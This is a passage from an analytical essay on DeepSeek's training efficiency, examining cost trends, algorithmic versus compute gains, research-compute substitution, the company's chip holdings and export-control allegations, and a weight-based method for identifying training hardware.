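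Whether V3 fits the trend depends on what Sonnet cost, which Amodei gave only as a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eightfold saving predicts $3.75 million for V3, and the actual $5.6 million was about 50% higher. If Sonnet cost $60 million, the prediction is $7.5 million, and V3 cost about a quarter less. The predicted and actual costs match if Sonnet cost about $45 million.

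The factor of 3 to 4 is also a little high by Amodei's own account. He thought V3 trailed by 7 to 10 months. If efficiency improves 4 times a year, that lag gives a saving of only 2.2 to 3.2 times, or 4.5 to 6.3 times with the allowance for a weaker model.

The trend itself is a guess, and published estimates are lower. Amodei started from a 2020 figure of 1.68 times a year, which came from his former team at OpenAI and was for image recognition. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had improved by 2.83 times a year, or about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the total might be ten times too high, because later models used both better algorithms and more compute, and a statistical analysis can attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed both estimates and arrived at about 2.1 times a year by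 extrapolating from their own experiments.

The table shows what each rate predicts for V3, keeping Amodei's factor of 2 for weaker performance. DeepSeek's reported cost was $5.6 million.

| Assumption | Expected cost if Sonnet cost $30 million | Expected cost if Sonnet cost $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's saving of 8 times | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
| 4 times a year, 7 to 10 months | $4.7–6.7 million | $9.5–13.4 million |
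| 2.83 times a year, 7 to 10 months | $6.3–8.2 million | $12.6–16.4 million |
| 2.1 times a year, 7 to 10 months | $8.1–9.7 million | $16.2–19.5 million |

V3 was on or slightly behind trend only if Sonnet's cost was near the low end and costs were falling as fast as Amodei guessed. In most of the other cases, V3 was ahead by a factor of up to 3.5. But the lower rates count only algorithms, while Amodei's figure also includes savings from better engineering and cheaper hardware, so the comparison isn't quite fair to him.

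The allowance for weaker performance matters as much as the rate. Without it, every expected cost in the table doubles, and V3 is ahead of trend in every row. Amodei published no calculation behind the factor of 2, and V3 beat Sonnet on 16 of 22 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. But Epoch AI independently placed DeepSeek about six months behind the American laboratories in software efficiency, which is a factor of 2 if efficiency quadruples every year.

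Amodei also compared V3 with an earlier fall in prices. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, performed better and cost users about a tenth as much. The comparison is weak support because prices are poor evidence of training costs.

Amodei had a commercial and political interest in whether the efficiency gain was ahead of trend. He also knew Sonnet's training cost, the one number that could settle the question, but gave only a range wide enough to fit either conclusion. His claim may be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

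A better objection to Amodei is that V3 was far ahead of any comparable published model. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3. If efficiency improves 4 times a year, the compute needed should fall by a factor of 1.8 in five months, but V3 used an eleventh of Llama's compute and did better on most tests. By this comparison, V3 was about six times ahead of trend.

Both arguments can be right, because they use different reference points. Meta's model still used a dense design, so it was probably well behind the most efficient methods of the time. The leading closed laboratories did not publish their methods, so V3 may have been a large advance on public knowledge while only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI could do privately. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply, which would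 make sense if the methods were already widespread or easy to copy.

### DeepSeek's efficiency as a company

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, tried to separate the efficiency of individual companies from progress that the whole field shares. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and none was a reasoning model. They fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder.

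An effect of x corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(x ÷ 0.79). DeepSeek's company effect is 0.282, which means it got about 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers used as the baseline.

DeepSeek's estimated efficiency advantage was the lowest of the ten major developers. The equivalent figures are about 4.8 for Meta, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team and 60 for Microsoft, which specialised in small models. The DeepSeek estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage, since its standard error is consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of about 8.

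Shared progress came to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, this averages about 3.4 times a year, not far below Amodei's guess. But the effect was already as large in the middle period as in the last, so the regression shows no shared improvement in the months leading up to V3. The standard errors are large enough that some improvement could have gone undetected.

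DeepSeek's average is low, but V3 could still be a very efficient model from a company whose earlier ones were ordinary. Even after allowing for company and date, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

The study's method of counting compute may also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. The study multiplies parameters by tokens, and its description of the method does not distinguish active parameters from total ones. If Mertens and colleagues used the total for V3, they overstated its compute by a factor of 18. For closed models, they used outside estimates that they acknowledge are very uncertain. The one they used for GPT-4.5 is about 4e27 FLOP, at least eight times what Epoch AI's figures for the model's chips and training time imply.

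That matters for one of the study's main results, that scale accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The study compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which supposedly used 5,000 times as much compute. If GPT-4.5 took 5e26 FLOP or less, compute grew at most about 600-fold, and better methods must have contributed more than the study found. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was estimated, and scale remained the largest factor.

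The ranking changed when the analysis covered only the 61 larger models from major developers. Converting the company effects in the same way makes DeepSeek about 7 times as efficient as Meta, roughly level with Google, and behind Anthropic by a factor of 2.4 and OpenAI by a factor of 4. The exact factors mean little, because each company has only a handful of models in this group and the doubts about compute apply fully here. The order is more informative because it agrees with the comparisons of individual models, which also put DeepSeek well ahead of Meta in 2024 and probably not ahead of the leading closed laboratories.

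## Whether better algorithms can replace compute

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with about an eleventh of the compute, so better methods can replace some hardware. But "algorithms can replace compute" has at least three meanings, and in 2025 people often argued for one with evidence for another. It can mean that better methods let a company reach a fixed level of ability with less compute, that they let a company catch a rival with more chips, or that researchers can find them without much compute. A discovery might make today's best model ten times cheaper to train, yet leave the richest company as far ahead as before and have taken thousands of chips to find.

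### Reaching a fixed level

Hardly anyone disputes that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, but people disagree about how fast. The estimates used to judge whether V3 was on trend ranged from 2.1-fold to 4-fold a year, and newer ones vary more widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite two estimates, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, that cover the later stages of training as well as pre-training.

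The highest figure by far is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least compute any model had used to reach a given score on the Intelligence Index. Averaged over many score levels, this minimum fell about 60-fold a year.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The loss on ordinary text depends mainly on how well a model was pre-trained. A benchmark score also rises if the developer adds reinforcement learning, picks training text that suits the test or trains on a stronger model's answers. The 60-fold figure includes all of these gains as algorithmic progress. Matching an existing score therefore takes much less compute than reaching it first.

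DeepSeek's models are strong evidence that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. V3's advantage over Llama depends on what counts as equal performance, but V3 used less compute by a factor of at least four in every version of the comparison. V4-Flash, which beat V3.2 with less pre-training compute, is a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek made both models and ran the same tests on them.

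Companies don't necessarily spend less when costs fall. Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek that more intelligent systems are so valuable that companies put the savings into training better models, and stop only when they run out of money. If he is right, every company trains the best model it can afford, and the important question is how a better method changes their ranking.

### Catching a rival with more chips

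The usual way to combine hardware and methods in one number is effective compute:

E = A × C

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a rich company has 100 units of compute, a poor company has 10, and both start with an efficiency of 1. If the poor company finds a method that is ten times as efficient, both have an effective compute of 100 and their models should be about equally good. Once the rich company adopts the method, its effective compute rises to 1,000. Both companies now have better models than before, but the rich company again has ten times as much effective compute.

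How much the poor company gains therefore depends on how long the rich one takes to copy it. Suppose the rich company does no research of its own and adopts every published method after T months. The poor company's lead in efficiency then comes only from the improvements it found in the last T months. To cancel a tenfold gap in hardware, that lead must stay at a factor of ten, so the poor company must become 10^(12/T) times as efficient every year.

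| Time until the rival adopts a method | Yearly improvement needed if the rival has 10 times the compute | If the rival has 3 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 times | 81 times |
| 6 months | 100 times | 9 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |

A company that makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, a normal rate for the field, could keep up with a rival that has three times its compute but takes a year to copy its ideas. Against a rival with ten times its compute, it would need a head start of about two years on every idea. Rivals also do their own research, so in practice the company would need a longer head start.

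Copying a method takes time even when it is public. Epoch AI considered how companies with little compute might copy those with a lot, and pointed out that even a company that understood a new method at once would need a new training run of perhaps three months. It would also need time to work out which details matter. A rich company copying DeepSeek faces the same delays, but it has more chips for testing those details. DeepSeek made copying easier by publishing its designs in detail and releasing some of its software.

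Poorer companies also learn from richer ones. Epoch AI doubted that this could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders' methods, they would need to experiment less.

The rich company may also have had an equally good method all along and kept it secret. Then its effective compute was already 1,000 while the poor company's was 10. The discovery raises the poor company to 100 and cuts the gap from a hundredfold to tenfold, but the poor company never catches up. Publishing the method gives the rich company nothing new. V3 was probably closer to this case than to the first, since it was well ahead of Meta's published methods but probably not ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's private ones.

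Growth in effective compute also allows a rough prediction of how far a company with less compute will lag. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and pre-training efficiency by a factor of about 3. Together these raise effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year. At that pace, a company with equally efficient methods and a tenth of the leaders' compute should be 10 to 11 months behind them.

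DeepSeek's actual lag has mostly been shorter than predicted. The estimates for V4-Pro range from about two to eight months, although DeepSeek trained it with perhaps a tenth or less of the compute of a large American run. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Better algorithms may explain DeepSeek's shorter lag, but so may training on rivals' outputs. The prediction is also crude, because the growth rates mostly describe pre-training and the American companies don't always use their largest training runs for their best models.

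DeepSeek's record is therefore only weak evidence that better algorithms can close the gap with a richer rival. DeepSeek has stayed within months of the leaders with far smaller training runs, but it tripled its pre-training compute for V4 when it wanted to narrow the gap.

### Gains that grow with scale

The formula E = A × C holds only if a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does, so they write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier ones.

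The Transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder. To reach a loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. (Both losses exclude 1.9 points that the researchers assumed no model could remove.)

The reason is that the two curves have different slopes. The removable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

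f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Going from a loss of 3.4 to 2.5 takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute, and 100^0.28 is about 3.6, which accounts for the rise from 7.9 to 29.

A steeper curve gives the biggest advantage to the company with the most compute. If two companies both use LSTMs and one has ten times the compute, its removable loss is about 14% lower. If both switch to Transformers, both improve, but the difference grows to about 19%.

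Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws implied that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Following the older advice wastes little compute in a small training run, but the waste grows with the compute budget.

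They then extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale the move from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352 times, the better division of compute 3.7 times, and everything else they counted 2.6 times. The product is about 3,360. Because gains multiply, they measured each one's share in logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%.

Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both matter far more at large scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the large-scale budget, the total gain may be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

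If this is right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress is really due to growth in compute, which made an existing algorithm more valuable. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did. For someone limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

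The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, so small errors in the slopes matter a great deal. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while V3 uses 37 billion for each token, and the 2023 compute budget is at least ten thousand times what the LSTMs needed to reach the lower of the two losses. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case. They also acknowledge that few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. And they assumed that a mixture of experts, the design behind most of DeepSeek's saving, gives the same twofold gain at every scale.

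Sanderson and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by looking for changes that help even without much compute. They trained two small versions of GPT-2 and measured how much less compute each change needed to reach the same loss. A figure below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
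|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which mark word order by rotation | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which looks at only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They concluded that the first group is independent of compute and could improve models even if nobody got another chip. The 3.5-fold gain in a small model supports this conclusion. But their numbers also show that the combined gain fell by almost half when the model was a little more than twice as large, so "independent" is too strong. Unlike the Transformer's gain, which grows with scale, a gain that shrinks with scale would help a poor company catch up a little.

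The results for the other group are harder to interpret. Sanderson and colleagues expected multi-query and sparse attention to improve with scale, and they did, but neither showed a gain over the baseline even in the larger model. Neither test was fair, since multi-query attention is mainly meant to speed up text generation and sparse attention is meant for very long texts. The reported gains also conflict with the reported losses. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, so by the study's definition the gain should be at least 1.

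Sanderson and colleagues also class mixtures of experts as dependent on compute, but they relied on the literature and did not train one. They argue that the largest benefits appear above about 10²³ FLOP, and that a small model has too little capacity for its experts to specialise. Epoch AI published a summary of the work in which this became the claim that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale.

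Later research supports the claim that the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models grows with compute. Forethought cites two studies that both found this, though their estimates of the gain differ. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. DeepSeek's own tests are consistent with this pattern, since its design reduced compute by a factor of about 2.5 at 16 billion parameters and 3.5 in an early test at 145 billion.

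V3's pre-training compute was well above the level at which Sanderson and colleagues expect a mixture-of-experts design to become worthwhile. A company with a few dozen chips could have read the same papers but gained much less from them. So DeepSeek's largest pre-training saving depended on already having a lot of compute, though much less than its American rivals had.

### The compute needed to find a method

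If the best methods show their value only at scale, a company with few chips may also have trouble finding them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the original paper and noted how much hardware the researchers had used.

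Many of the discoveries took little compute. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. Nine of the 36 discoveries needed almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check whether it got worse. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, because a method for training on hundreds of chips has to be tested on that many.

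Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This may be too optimistic, because the catalogue counts a new activation function as much as the Transformer, so half of the innovations does not mean half of the progress. Barnett also included only successful, published work. For every idea that reached Llama 3 or V3, others failed, and he had no way to count the compute they used. On the other hand, researchers with few chips could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results, so the figures show what people used rather than the minimum they needed.

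The compute used for each innovation also rose, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among those that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, nearly a third of what V3's pre-training took.

DeepSeek's own five entries all fall in the more expensive half of the catalogue:

| DeepSeek's innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
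|---|---|
| Balancing experts with biases | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Testing fill-in-the-middle training, in which the model predicts missing text from both sides | 8.6 × 10²² |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction | 1.7 × 10²³ |

Together they come to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or a sixth of V3's pre-training compute. V3's cluster could have done that work in about nine days. Eight H100s, running as efficiently as Meta's did for Llama 3.1, would have needed more than five years.

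By the standard formula, nearly all of the compute in DeepSeekMoE went to two long training runs, one for the 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts and one for the dense 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek compared it with. DeepSeek had first compared its design with Google's on small models, which took only about 2% as much compute and already showed its advantage. The two long runs tested whether that advantage would last in a model worth releasing.

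This distinction helps reconcile the low-compute discoveries in Barnett's catalogue with gains that depend on scale. Researchers can often find a promising idea with small models. But before a company commits a full training run to the idea, it needs to know that the idea still works at hundreds of times the size, and a shortage of chips makes that hard to test. The company can reduce this testing only by extrapolating well from small runs or by relying on large runs that others publish.

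### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A company with few chips might compensate by hiring more or better researchers, who could design each experiment more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use more than twice as much, σ is above 1 and the two are substitutes. If they don't change the mix at all, σ is 0, and extra researchers are useless without more compute.

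The value matters enormously to a company in DeepSeek's position. With compute K, researchers L and equal weight on both, the standard formula for research effort is

effort = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table compares a company that has a tenth of its rival's compute with that rival. The weights are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them:

| σ | Research effort with equal numbers of researchers | Researchers needed to draw level |
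|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% of the rival's | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.89 | 29% | 24 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

The first and last rows are close to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got from a single dataset. They studied whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves quickly without more chips, which depends on the same elasticity. Their dataset covers staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and has 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

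In the first model, the inputs to research are people and raw compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than its relative price fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore 2.58, so the two inputs look like good substitutes.

The second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models, instead of raw compute. That number is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Compute got cheaper, but frontier runs grew even faster, so the price of one such experiment rose relative to wages. Companies did not cut experiments per researcher as they would have if the two were substitutes. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this model, adding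 researchers achieves almost nothing without also adding frontier-scale experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, which pushes the estimate towards zero whatever the true value is. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. In the first model, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Adding the size of frontier runs to the calculation also changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

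In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive. They cite the estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with research compute being a third of training compute, unless the press report counted many experiments as training. They would like companies to randomly vary how much staff and compute different teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the compute or both.

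Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and may get better at it. The group, which includes academics as well as senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also says that more data is needed.

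In the second model, how much a company's research compute limits it depends on the size of the models it wants to train, not on how much compute its rival has. V3 was a small training run by American standards, so DeepSeek had enough chips for many experiments at or near V3's size, but the same chips would have allowed very few at the size of GPT-4.5. A company can therefore have plenty of compute for research on efficient mid-sized models and far too little for research on the largest ones, which fits the kind of progress DeepSeek made.

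DeepSeek's record is moderately strong evidence that a company with a few thousand chips and a capable staff can discover methods that the rest of the field thinks worth copying. It did so with published experiments that used a fraction of the compute of one V3 run. But it started from ideas that Google and others had developed, and it tested them at a scale few universities could afford. Its success is therefore not evidence that a company with a few dozen chips could do the same.

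The evidence is also from a time when people did nearly all of the research. Companies now run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments, and these agents need compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though they think companies probably still spend much less on running AI for research than on staff and experiments. In 2024 DeepSeek could partly offset a shortage of chips by hiring good engineers. That will become harder if agents take over more of the engineering, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer agents.

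## Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's record shows what a company can do with limited compute only if DeepSeek's compute was in fact limited. The company has never published a full count of its chips. It has named the ones it used for particular models, and outsiders have estimated the rest. US officials and reporters have accused it of obtaining chips that the export rules bar from China.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

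DeepSeek's oldest chips are in a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that the hedge fund High-Flyer bought in 2021, before the United States restricted them. Algorithmic trading firms such as High-Flyer often run their own data centres, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out. The cluster also helped DeepSeek recruit, because few other Chinese companies had one, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. MIT Technology Review reported that some estimates of the A100 stockpile ran as high as 50,000, but DeepSeek's own paper on the cluster, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), describes 10,000.

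DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. The 512 may have come from the same cluster, since R1's training started from the finished V3 base model. The two figures therefore show only that DeepSeek had at least 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek could have legally bought many more. Allen, a policy researcher, told the US House science committee that Nvidia's sales in China came to more than $9 billion in the year or so that the H800 could be legally sold there. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 10,000 H800s would have made up about 3% of those sales.

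### The estimate of 50,000 chips

The best-known estimate comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. These included about 10,000 each of the H800 and H100. The other 30,000 were presumably H20s, the version Nvidia made for China after the October 2023 rules. Patel and colleagues also said that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order.

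Some people repeated the figure as 50,000 H100s, which greatly exaggerates it. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so it is good at generating text, but it does only about 15% as much arithmetic per second. Converting each type by its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic gives a better idea of the fleet's size:

| Chip | Estimated number | Speed relative to an H100 | Equivalent in H100s |
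|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

Patel and colleagues did not explain how they got the count, and referred readers to a data product that SemiAnalysis sells. Analysts usually start such estimates with the number of chips Nvidia made or sold in a region. They divide that total among the known buyers, using contacts at server makers and resellers, and compare the result with anything the buyers have disclosed. This method works better for a whole country than for one small customer. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia had produced over a million of its China-specific chips in nine months, so 30,000 would be about 3% of the supply. A small error in dividing up the total could double DeepSeek's estimated share or reduce it to zero.

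DeepSeek's job advertisements give the estimate some support. Patel and colleagues noted that the advertisements promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs. Job advertisements can exaggerate, but DeepSeek would have struggled to make that offer with only the H800s it disclosed and a shared A100 cluster.

A company with this many chips may still do a small final training run, because it also needs chips for research and for serving users. The chips are often spread across different places, as some of DeepSeek's were, and a training run works best on chips in one place.

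DeepSeek's known work would still have used a surprisingly small share of the fleet's capacity. In a year, 20,000 H100s and H800s provide about 175 million GPU hours. The final runs of V3 and R1 took 2.93 million, or less than 2% of that. If final runs made up the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total including experiments would be between 13 and 31 million GPU hours, or at most about 18% of the fleet's capacity. V2 and other models, DeepSeek's users and High-Flyer's trading could have taken up much of the rest, and DeepSeek may not have had all the chips for the whole of 2024. But SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated the number of chips, and nothing DeepSeek has published rules that out.

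### The disputed H100s

The 10,000 H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate, because from October 2022 Nvidia needed a licence to sell that chip to China. In June 2025 US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Asia Times reported that one of them, from the State Department, accused the company of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the rules. The official also alleged that it had sought remote access to American chips in foreign data centres. According to Notebookcheck's summary, three people in the industry told Reuters that DeepSeek did have some H100s but probably far fewer than 50,000, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's figure but also with a few hundred.

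Nvidia replied that its own review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had an interest in saying so because it wanted to keep selling to China, and Allen observed that DeepSeek would have good reason to conceal any H100s it had. The officials published no evidence.

The H800 account is probably true for V3 itself. DeepSeek's engineers described in detail the design choices they had made because of the H800's slow links, and they are unlikely to have invented this. Nvidia's internal records also support the account. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, cited them in a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes. Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support in getting the most out of its H800s. If so,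 some of the efficiency credited to DeepSeek's engineers came with Nvidia's help.

If DeepSeek also had H100s, it could have done more work besides V3's final training run. The cost of that run would hardly change, because the H100 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H800s used for it.

### How short of compute DeepSeek was

American companies had much larger fleets. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024. At $2 per GPU hour, that would be enough to rent about 400,000 H100s for a year, and the $5 billion that went to research and development would be enough for about 285,000. Both figures are rough, since OpenAI also used older chips and negotiated its own prices. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had the equivalent of fewer than 28,000 H100s.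 Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than that in a single training run for GPT-4.5.

DeepSeek therefore had at most a tenth of the compute of the richest American companies. It still had more than many people assumed in January 2025, when they pictured a tiny company getting by on 2,000 second-rate chips. Even without any H100s or H20s, DeepSeek would have had an A100 cluster and a few thousand H800s, far more than most universities and start-ups could get.

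Export controls were only part of the reason for DeepSeek's chip shortage. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's chips cost around $1 billion. Ten times as many chips would have cost about $10 billion, which is more than DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round in 2026 and surely more than High-Flyer could have spent in 2023. Liang said that money had never been the problem, and he may well have meant that he could have paid for more chips than he was allowed to buy. But even without the controls, DeepSeek would still have had far less compute than OpenAI.

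### The Blackwell allegations

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, and US rules bar its export to China without a licence. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited six people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. They said the chips were smuggled into China after first going to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the companies that developed the server equipment inspected the installations there before the smugglers took the servers apart and brought them into China in pieces.

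Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling*.

The US government made the same accusation in February 2026, two months before V4 came out. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips before releasing the model. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

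### Traces of the chips in published weights

If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, it missed one. In November 2026 the researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which presents technical evidence that anyone can examine. DePue used only the models' published weights (their parameters).

The method relies on how training begins. Every parameter needs a starting value, and the software takes these values from a generator whose numbers look random but follow entirely from one number, the seed. A GPU fills in billions of values quickly by dividing the job among many parallel threads. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to a team of writers, each with a fixed list of numbers, filling a long row of boxes. Changing the number of writers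 puts the same numbers in different boxes.

For a large job, the software uses 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processors, so an H800 with 132 processors has 270,336 threads and a B200 with 148 has 303,104. In a simplified version of the scheme, the 300,000th parameter gets the second number from thread 29,664 on an H800, but the first number from thread 300,000 on a B200.

Training then changes the parameters but leaves traces of their starting values. A model's vocabulary includes some reserved tokens that never occur in the training text, and the rows of parameters for those tokens keep their starting values almost exactly. Most other parameters keep a faint correlation with their starting values.

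DePue recovered the chip type in three steps:

1. He tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, and picked the one that best reproduced the surviving traces.
2. He tested that combination, without further adjustment, on parameters he had kept out of the search.
3. For two models, V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, he generated the starting values again on real Blackwell chips and compared them with the published ones.

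With so many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above a typical random result. For the six Blackwell models he identified, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

He also checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the developer every time. For example, Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-3 Ultra lists the GB200, a Blackwell chip with 152 processors, for one phase of training, and the method also found 152 from the model's weights.

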